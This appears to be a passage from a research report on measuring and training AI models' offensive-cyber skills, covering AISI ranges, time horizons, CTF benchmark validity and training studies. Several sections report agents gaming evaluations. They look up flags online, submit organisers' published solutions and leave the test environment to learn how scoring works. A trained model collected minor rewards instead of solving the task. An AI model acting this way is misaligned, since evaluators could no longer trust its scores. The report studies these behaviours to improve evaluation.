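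Both ranges were easy targets, with a planted attack route, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, over five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a network where nobody has planted one. The model receives no guidance beyond its objective, which is to gain administrator control of the research part of the network.

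On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

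The five-hour headline figure is from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy was saturated as a pass-or-fail test the first time AISI used it, but the two models that solved it still differ in median time and cost by a factor of more than two and a half.

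Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company would be:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse such work.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

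The setup error is the most awkward of these. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively began as attackers with a foothold in the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well the models move through a hardened network, but weak evidence of how well they get into one. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits, including a built-in Windows protection turned off for compatibility and software updates that stopped before September 2026. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Its size could have made the test easier or harder, since a bigger network takes more work to search but offers more ways in.

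None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since it had the same advantages and had come out only in July. AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, a bigger token budget or different prompts. On The Last Ones, evaluators can count how many of the 32 steps a failed model completed, but a range without a planted route has no fixed list of steps, so it's hard to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or got nowhere. The jump in results is as sharp as any in this field, but the test is poorly suited to showing whether the underlying skill also jumped.

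AISI was more struck by how the models won. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, but those had a planted route, so models needed less original research to get through them.

### Measuring skill in hours of expert work

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared with each other. Time horizons are an attempt to put results on one scale. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then test models on tasks of many lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR developed the method for software tasks.

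In the usual version, a model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Researchers choose the h and b that best fit the model's actual successes and failures. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. So a horizon means nothing without its success rate.

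The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time. Peters (2025) did this first for hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, using five benchmarks with tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, followed in 2026 with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder reports its results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI has published two estimates from its own CTF-style tasks.

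| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Previous five years | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Recent estimates of the doubling time agree fairly well, at around five months, and Lyptus's two figures suggest that growth sped up. But these estimates are less certain than their decimal places imply. When AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months. The recalculation used only existing models, so it can't show how the next model will change the estimate.

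Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the next new models, broke the trend. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI says it is unclear whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. Neither AISI's nor Lyptus's figures include the GPT-6 models.

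Unlike the doubling times, the horizons vary widely between studies. Peters gave the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of six minutes at 50% success. Lyptus put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, at about three hours. Together, those figures imply a doubling time of well under two months, which neither study found for its own models. The gap more likely arises because the studies used different tasks, budgets and human times. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) also notes that each model in the earlier study had only one try at a task.

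A larger token budget can matter as much as a new generation of models. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex a second try at the tasks it had failed, with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the firm's work. At the recent growth rate Lyptus measured, models would need about ten months to improve that much. Part of the gain must come from the second try itself, since the model kept its earlier successes and could only add to them. AISI caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens per task, although it knows this understates what models can do, because with more tokens they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

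The growth rate also depends on the unit of measurement. In SCONE-bench, an Anthropic benchmark, models attack simulated copies of 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), and the score is the total amount of money they would have taken. Cheng and colleagues found that this total doubled every 0.7 months for Claude models since Opus 4.5. With only 12 contracts, one more success can add millions of dollars, so the total is a better guide to possible losses than to skill.

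The human completion times are also partly guesswork. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which now determine the result. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. Measuring the current models properly would require writing tasks that take experts days and paying several experts to complete them.

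## How far does a captured flag prove skill?

Most of these scores come from counting captured flags, or other results a program can check as easily. The count can be too high because agents sometimes get the answer without solving the task, or too low because some tests stop agents early or include tasks that nobody can solve. These errors are often larger than the gap between two rival models, but they seem too small to explain the rise in scores since 2023.

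### Looking up the answer

Players publish solutions to old competitions. A model may have read one in training, which is called contamination, or an agent may find one online during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that contamination can occur even when agents have no internet access, and that agents can look up answers even when the benchmark was released after the model.

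In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave three older models 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, then entered them in five live competitions whose puzzles had no public solutions yet. With up to three tries per puzzle, the models solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. The gap could exist because the models had seen solutions to the old puzzles in training, but the new puzzles may also have been harder. A website that tracks competitions gives the two groups similar difficulty ratings, but it rates whole competitions, not individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

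Looking up answers had a clearer effect. With web search, one agent's score on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source.

How common cheating is depends heavily on the setup. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, reported successful cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found signs of cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks with web search available and, at first, no rule against searching for solutions. Part of the difference comes from how cheating was counted. CAISI's figure is a share of all attempts, including failures, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for the name of the challenge or competition, even if it didn't turn up a solution.

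They then repeated the test with two versions of a rule against cheating. The strict version listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

| Instruction | Successes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Short rule | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Strict rule | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The last column rises because a model that looks up an answer could often have worked it out. With no rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only eight honestly. Under the short rule it passed 20, all honestly. Counting only the eight honest passes would therefore have badly underrated its skill. A fairer way to estimate the inflation in pass rates is to compare the 41.5% of tasks that models passed with no rule to the 34–36% they solved honestly under a rule.

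Kouremetis and colleagues also note that Anthropic reported near-perfect Cybench scores for Opus 4.6 without reporting any audit for cheating. In their test, under the strict rule, Opus 4.6 solved 17 of the 23 tasks (74%) without cheating, with one 30-minute attempt at each. That is well short of 100% but far above the 17.5% that the best model scored on the full benchmark in 2024.

Evaluators can cut agents off from the internet to stop them looking up answers, but this also stops them reading documentation, as a human hacker would. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for cyber tests, in which agents can install software and visit a short list of approved sites. OpenAI instead blocked particular pages in a study of its open-weight model gpt-oss. None of these restrictions stops a model from using answers it memorised in training, so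 evaluators also need new tasks, such as those in live competitions, AISI's private ranges or OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws.

Evaluators can also check transcripts for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Asking the models cannot replace this review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation went outside the test environment, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

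### How agents reached 1,056 flags

Cheating is only one way to get a flag without carrying out the intended attack. In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published a study that traced where each flag came from. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Three of the models were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2).

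For each attempt, they put the agent's actions in order and found the moment when the flag first appeared. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then looked for an earlier step in which the agent had actually exploited the target. Human reviewers settled the cases where the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Share |
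|---|---|
| It carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The middle group should count as showing some skill. It would include a model that undid the letter shift in the toy{green_apple} puzzle without running any code. With that group counted, about five flags in six reflect some skill, and the rest are doubtful.

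In 151 of the doubtful cases the flag was exposed, meaning that the agent could read it without the intended attack, while only 17 involved memory or an outside source. These counts don't settle how much contamination matters, because a model that remembered a published method and carried it out against the target would count as having attacked it.

The doubtful share also varied by benchmark, from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small set of puzzles, to 31.0% on Cybench. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%. Some models changed places in the ranking because their scores were close together, even though the drops were similar in size.

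Some of the shortcuts began with a broken test. In one Cybench attempt, Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target at all, so it found the organisers' solution in their public code repository and submitted the flag printed there. The attempt still counted as a success.

There seems to be no easy way to catch these cases. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. The same command can be careful analysis in one attempt and a lucky find in another, depending on what came before it. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 attempts agreed with the full method on 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the undemonstrated ones. That agreement is good but leaves some doubt about the exact percentages.

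### Unexamined routes in training data

An undeserved flag makes a benchmark score too high, and if it is used in training, it can also change the model. Milner and colleagues point out that Zhuo and colleagues trained their models on 486 trajectories that had passed a flag check, although nobody had examined how the agents reached the flags. If one in six was doubtful there too, the models would have learned something other than the intended attack from about 80 of them. That number is only an illustration, since the models and the puzzles were different.

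Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. An agent that stumbles on an exposed flag gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that breaks into the target, so training makes the stumbling more likely. If a model scores higher after CTF training, it may have become better at hacking, or just better at finding flags in carelessly built puzzles. These skills overlap, because real attackers also look for passwords and keys left exposed. To separate them, researchers would have to read the trajectories or test the model on targets where no flag is left exposed.

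### Progress that a flag count misses

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a test designed to give credit for partial progress, which a flag count doesn't measure. It has ten vulnerable virtual machines of low to moderate difficulty. For each machine, the researchers used a published solution to write a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it reaches, averaged over three runs.

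| Model | Developer | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenAI | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | 22% |
| Devstral 2512 | Mistral AI | 21% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | Xiaomi | 20% |
| Palmyra X5 | Writer | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 16% |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 13% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Qwen | 12% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | NVIDIA | 5% |

In preliminary testing, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines. Counting flags would have given every agent a score of zero and hidden a sevenfold difference between the best and the worst.

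DeepRed came out in April 2026 but did not test the strongest models of that month. The researchers excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. That month, Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack, and GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations from start to finish, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The tests differ, so the comparison is indirect, but DeepRed's 35% clearly doesn't show what the best models could do in spring 2026, let alone now.

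Its account of why agents failed is more useful. Most knew the standard tools. They made most of their progress in the first 20 of their 60 permitted steps, then tended to get lost, repeating failed commands or starting over. Some got into a machine as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to gain full control. Like GPT-4's failures in 2023, these failures would hurt an agent in any long task. They fit the view that general progress explains much of the later growth in hacking scores, though a test of ten cheap models can't establish that.

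Partial credit also depends on judging correctly whether an agent reached each checkpoint. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one AI model summarise each trajectory and another grade the summary. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human graders agreed at 0.78, and the best pair of models agreed with humans at 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the grading. Checkpoints also count equally regardless of difficulty, so a score of 35% doesn't mean the agent was about a third of the way to solving the hard part.

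### One model, several scores

GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 76% on OpenAI's professional CTF tasks but reached 35% of the checkpoints in DeepRed. The two evaluations differ in their tasks, harness, budget and number of attempts, and any of these can change a score greatly.

A model's score depends partly on its harness. In the live competitions that Lee and colleagues entered, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the puzzles in one harness and 5.1% in another. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that matching the harness to the model improved results in attack-defence contests by up to 2.6 times.

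Token budgets matter at least as much. AISI ran seven models on two of its ranges and found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount. Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

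A tight token budget can also make growth look slower than it is, because newer models get more out of extra tokens. According to AISI figures in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about two hours to 14. It also cut the estimated doubling time from 67–91 days to 40–50. Both ranges are much shorter than the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February, presumably because they include the models that broke the earlier trend.

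If newer models outperform older ones mainly when allowed to work for longer, some of the growth in cyber scores reflects a better ability to work productively for a long time. Developers want that ability for every kind of task and can train it without any security material, so this part of the growth could have come without security training.

Benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they count, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Cybench and AISI's ranges use the average result of a single attempt, SCONE-bench allows eight, OpenAI's CTF score uses 12 out of 16, and OpenAI's ranges allow all 16. The same model can therefore look reliable on one company's chart and erratic on another's.

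Some tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI they estimate that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the required attack under the standard settings. GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% would then be 61–71% of the highest possible score. This leaves much less room for improvement than the raw score suggests, and failing a task is weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

### From puzzles to real targets

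Knowing about attacks is different from being able to carry them out. CAIBench, the collection that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues assembled, puts multiple-choice questions about security alongside CTF tasks, ranges and attack-defence contests. They sum up the results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution. Those percentages aren't directly comparable, since guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test and none on a CTF task. A comparison between models is more convincing:

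| Model | Security questions (CyberMetric) | Cybench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% |

All four models answered the questions about equally well, but the best solved three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. The kind of knowledge these questions test therefore does not explain the difference. Two of the models, alias0 and alias1, belong to Alias Robotics, which ran the study, so its ranking should be treated with some caution. But the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap.

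More recent work on 54 web targets had a similar result. According to eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026*, a report from a security conference, many of the failures came from poor execution rather than missing security knowledge. Reading about attacks in pretraining is evidently not enough. A model also needs practice at acting on what it knows, though these results don't show whether that practice has to involve security.

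Scores also drop on less familiar targets. The best-known CTF puzzles involve websites, ciphers and ordinary programs. On CAIBench's 27 challenges involving robots and industrial machines, alias1 solved six, mostly the simpler ones.

Most tests have no active defenders. Attack-defence contests do, although in these studies the defenders are other AI agents. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran agents in 23 such contests. The attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time, and the defenders patched their systems 54.3% of the time when they had no further constraints. Human defenders could make attacks harder still by noticing the attacker and shutting it out. GPT-6 Astra barely improved at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests, so a score from an undefended network probably overstates what the model could do against a company that is watching for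 attacks.

Results on real software partly test whether puzzle scores reflect real skill. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. At least some of the skill measured by puzzles evidently carries over to real software. But the project came with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

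## How have researchers trained models on security challenges, and what did it achieve?

If practice on security challenges teaches a model to hack, a model trained on some challenges should get better at others. Researchers have been testing this since 2025, mostly on small open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained models solved more unfamiliar challenges than before training. It is unclear how much of this improvement reflects security skill, because a model's score also rises when it stops misusing its tools or getting stuck.

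### Imitating successful attempts

The simplest approach is imitation, which Zhuo and colleagues used in CTF-Dojo. Its 658 challenges come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, provided the examples to imitate, capturing flags in 1,006 attempts. To stop easy challenges from dominating, the researchers kept at most two successes per challenge, which left 486 trajectories.

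They then trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on those trajectories. They tested the models on 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, none of which were in the training set. The largest model's pass@1 rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, or from 71 tasks to 103. Half of the 32 extra tasks it solved were high school puzzles from InterCode-CTF. On Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, it solved seven, up from two.

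The results table and conclusion of the current preprint give a best gain of 9.9 points, which matches the scores above. The preprint's abstract still has an older figure of 11.6 points, as does the abstract that Zhuo and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025.

The trained model solved five more test tasks than DeepSeek-V3-0324, the better of its two teachers. A lead that small could be luck, but a student could plausibly match its teachers this way because it is trained only on their successes.

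The researchers also gave the teachers public writeups for 150 of the challenges, with any flags removed. With these hints, Qwen3-Coder solved 32.5% of the challenges instead of 23.9%. The researchers deleted the writeups from the trajectories before training, but the students still copied attempts whose key idea sometimes came from a human player. Imitation can therefore pass on security knowledge as well as good habits. Milner and colleagues warn that it can also pass on unexamined shortcuts.

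### Practising in an imaginary terminal

Working copies of old challenges are scarce because organisers rarely maintain them after a competition. Many more writeups survive, and *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train models on them without running any challenges.

One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played a contestant, who reasoned about the puzzle and typed commands. A second copy played the computer and made up the output of each command. The second copy could see the writeup and the flag, and it could drop a small hint when the contestant got stuck. Without these hints the contestant struggled to find flags. The researchers kept only attempts that ended in the correct flag. From 6,188 writeups they got 9,464 trajectories, which they used to train the same three Qwen3 models. The table shows pass@1 over the same 323 tasks:

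| Qwen3 model | Untrained | After CTF-Dojo (486 real attempts) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Cyber-Zero used about twenty times as many trajectories as CTF-Dojo, but its largest model solved only five more tasks. The two sets also differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Still, it suggests that a few hundred examples can produce much of these models' improvement, even though they can't contain much security knowledge.

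When Zhuo and colleagues trained on smaller portions of CTF-Dojo, scores rose almost in line with the number of trajectories, up to 486. This is evidence against the idea that the models were only learning how to format commands, because gains from formatting alone should have levelled off sooner.

### Rewarding the model's own attempts

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes the limits of training a model to imitate a stronger one. The model may pick up the stronger model's style without its ability, and it has no example to follow in situations the stronger model never faced. The study trains agents to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, first through imitation and then through reinforcement learning with a reward for verified success.

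Muzsai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on cryptography puzzles from Random-Crypto, a program that can generate almost unlimited numbers of them. It covers 50 families of puzzle and gives each new puzzle its own keys and flag. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and used another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the ability to run Python code and trained it with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same puzzle. Finding the flag earned the largest reward, with smaller rewards for a valid tool call, code that ran without errors, and an answer in the right format. On hard puzzles the model almost never found the flag and learned to collect the smaller rewards instead, so the researchers trained it only on easy ones.

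After training, the model solved 88–90% of the easy test puzzles at least once in eight tries, depending on the version of the training. Its score before training is less certain. The paper's introduction gives 35%, but its results tables imply 10%, which is the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, including the hard ones. For easy puzzles, 35% looks more plausible, because about 10% of single attempts at them succeeded early in training, and eight tries should do better than one unless the model always solves the same few puzzles. Even from 35%, the gain is large. The model was still unreliable. The version trained without hints solved 88% of the puzzles at least once, but only 24% in five or more of eight tries.

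Muzsai and colleagues also tracked what changed during the 250 training steps:

| Share of attempts | Start | End | When most of the change came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the right format | About 40% | Nearly 80% | First 50 steps |
| Code runs without errors | 39% | 56% | First 30 steps |
| Correct flag | 10% | 30% | Gradually, over the whole run |

At first the model often wrote usable code, then invented an answer without waiting for the code to run. Early training mostly fixed habits like this. The slower rise in correct flags suggests that the model also got better at solving the puzzles, although this improvement could have come from better use of Python rather than new knowledge of cryptography.

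### Flags without much hacking

The CTF format can also teach skills that have little to do with security. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that hide flags using 155 techniques, each based on a feature of Unix-style operating systems, such as file metadata. The agent has to know how the system works to find the flag, but it usually doesn't have to break into anything.

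Each practice machine contains eight flags, so an attempt that finds three earns more than an attempt that finds one. That reduces the number of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward.

Bradway and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B. One learned only from rewards. The other first had a short round of imitation to get it used to the harness. They tested both on 15 types of hiding technique that they had left out of training, and on InterCode-CTF:

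| Version of Qwen3-8B | New hiding techniques | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6% | 23% |
| Reward only | 27.6% | 32% |
| Imitation, then reward | 43.6% | 23% |

The model that improved most on the new hiding techniques did not improve on InterCode-CTF. The paper's abstract reports the 43.6% and the 32% together, although they come from two different models. Each model comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could give different results. If the pattern holds, brief training in one harness can improve a model's performance on tasks in that harness but reduce its gains elsewhere.

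### From puzzles to real bugs

More recent training projects use flaws in real software. *Mastermind* (2026) takes its rewards from CyberGym, where the agent has to trigger a known flaw. It gives partial credit for intermediate milestones. The model that carries out the attempts stays fixed, so any improvement has to come from better strategies.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used similar tasks to train a large general-purpose model. The bigger of its two versions has about a trillion parameters. The model gets a real program and a description of a known bug, and must find an input that triggers the bug. A simple checker then tests whether the input causes the right type of crash in the right place. Xiaomi chose this kind of task partly because OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, far more than there are CTF challenges.

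Security accounted for 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks and coding for 68%. Even at that share, the model made about 1,000 security attempts per training step, because each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. That is twice the number of trajectories in CTF-Dojo's entire training set, although many of Xiaomi's attempts would have failed.

Scores on Xiaomi's own cybersecurity test rose during the run, as did scores on coding, office workflows and visual design. Because Xiaomi trained on all the tasks at once, the rise in the cyber score could come from the security tasks, the coding tasks or both. Separating their effects would take a second run without the security tasks. Xiaomi considers triggering a bug a foundation for exploit development and CTF tasks. The security tasks reward only triggering the bug, so any skill the model gained at turning bugs into working attacks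 would be a by-product.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Several of these studies tested their models on tasks unlike those used in training, and the gains were mostly small. Muzsai and colleagues tried their cryptography-trained models on 120 picoCTF puzzles from six categories. Two versions solved 18% of the puzzles at least once in eight tries, and the third solved 8%. The paper gives both 7% and 10% as the figure for the untrained model. There was little room for improvement because 95 of the puzzles came with files that the agent could not handle well.

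Muzsai and colleagues also gave the models 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. One version's score rose from 4% to 19%, again counting any success in eight tries, while the other two hardly changed. The questions have four to eight options, so if each has one right answer, random guessing would get about two thirds of them right at least once in eight tries. To score only 4% or 19%, the models must usually have failed to give a usable answer. They take the improvement as a sign that the training taught problem-solving routines that transfer, but the version that improved had probably learned to finish its answers properly, so its higher score is weak evidence that it knew more cryptography.

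Bradway and colleagues found that their reward-only model improved most on InterCode-CTF's forensics puzzles, where it solved six of 15 instead of one. This makes sense, since forensics often involves searching for data in unusual places, but 15 puzzles is a small sample.

Bradway and colleagues also tested the models on 60 ordinary file-handling tasks unrelated to security. With a lenient pass mark, the untrained model passed 48, the reward-only model 52, and the model that began with imitation 42. With a stricter one, no model passed any. The researchers warn that the lenient pass mark is misleading, so the test is not good evidence that the training helped or hurt performance on unrelated tasks.

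Transfer from coding to security matters more for the question of whether hacking skill is a by-product. The best evidence in these studies comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of Qwen2.5-based models that other researchers had trained on software engineering. The models did badly on CTF tasks:

| Model | Before Cyber-Zero training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
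| SWE-agent-LM, 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging and writing code does not transfer to security. If that were true in general, it would be strong evidence against the by-product view, but their results suggest a narrower explanation. The smaller SWE-agent-LM scored zero because it could not follow the instructions in the new harness, which they attribute to severe overfitting to its software tasks. After Cyber-Zero training, it scored 16.7%, as well as the ordinary Qwen model did after the same training. About two thirds of that gain only brought it up to where the ordinary model had started.

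Narrow training on one kind of coding task can make a small model worse at everything else, including security. Companies train their leading models quite differently, on a broad mix of coding, tool use and reasoning.

### Better habits or new knowledge?

In both CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, the training trajectories followed the format of the harness that the researchers later used for testing. Part of the gain could therefore come from familiarity with that harness rather than security skill, and the two are difficult to separate.

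This effect could be large. Untrained Qwen3-8B solves 41.8% of InterCode-CTF in Zhuo and colleagues' harness but 23% in Bradway and colleagues' harness, which allowed half as many turns. That 19-point gap is larger than the 12 points that CTF-Dojo training added to the same model's score on this benchmark.

Testing a model in harnesses it has never seen can show whether its gains depend on the ones used in training. Xiaomi trained a model on coding tasks in four simple harnesses and tested it in three unfamiliar ones, where its average score rose from about 50% to 66%. Reinforcement learning across several harnesses can therefore teach coding skills that don't depend on any one of them. The same test with CTF tasks would show how much of the gain from security training carries over to unfamiliar harnesses.

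If training only makes rare successes more common, an untrained model should catch up when it gets more tries. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with up to five tries per task, and the trained models stayed ahead throughout. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of tasks with one try and 9.6% with two, compared with 2.0% and 3.0% for the untrained model. This suggests that training let the models solve some tasks they couldn't solve before. But five tries is not many, and an untrained model could also stay behind because it makes the same formatting mistake every time.

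Zhuo and colleagues report that their trained agents were better at reading messy program output and at making progress without getting stuck, which are both general skills. Most of the evidence suggests that these small models improved mainly in tool use and persistence, and somewhat in solving the puzzles themselves. None of these experiments clearly shows that a model learned new security facts. If any did, it was most likely through imitation, because the writeups behind the trajectories contain such facts.

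### How stronger models overtook these results

In 2025, Zhuo and colleagues could fairly call their trained models the best open-weight models on these benchmarks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.0% on the same 323 tasks, higher than both of their 32-billion-parameter models. Those two models each solved 17.5% of Cybench, which the leading models have since saturated.

*CT0* (2026), an October study of a small security specialist model, splits Cybench into 171 subtasks and allows one try at each, because the strongest models now solve more than 80% of the 33 whole challenges in its earlier comparisons when given three tries at each. The best model in the study solves 56.1% of the subtasks. The specialist, with 4 billion parameters, solves 36, while the general model it was built from solves 13. The specialist also beats a heavily compressed version of a general-purpose model with 27 billion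 parameters. These results suggest that specialisation can still make up for size when a model has to be small.

A stronger general model can also match a specialist without training on the same puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 92% of the Random-Crypto test puzzles at least once in eight tries, including hard ones, while the trained Llama model solved 88–90% of just the easy ones. OpenAI may have given o3 other security training, so this doesn't prove that its skill was a by-product of general training.

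Small models start with many easily fixed faults, such as inventing an answer before the code has run. Their gains from training are therefore a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a model that already uses its tools well. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss tests this more directly.

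## How much does such training add to an already strong model?

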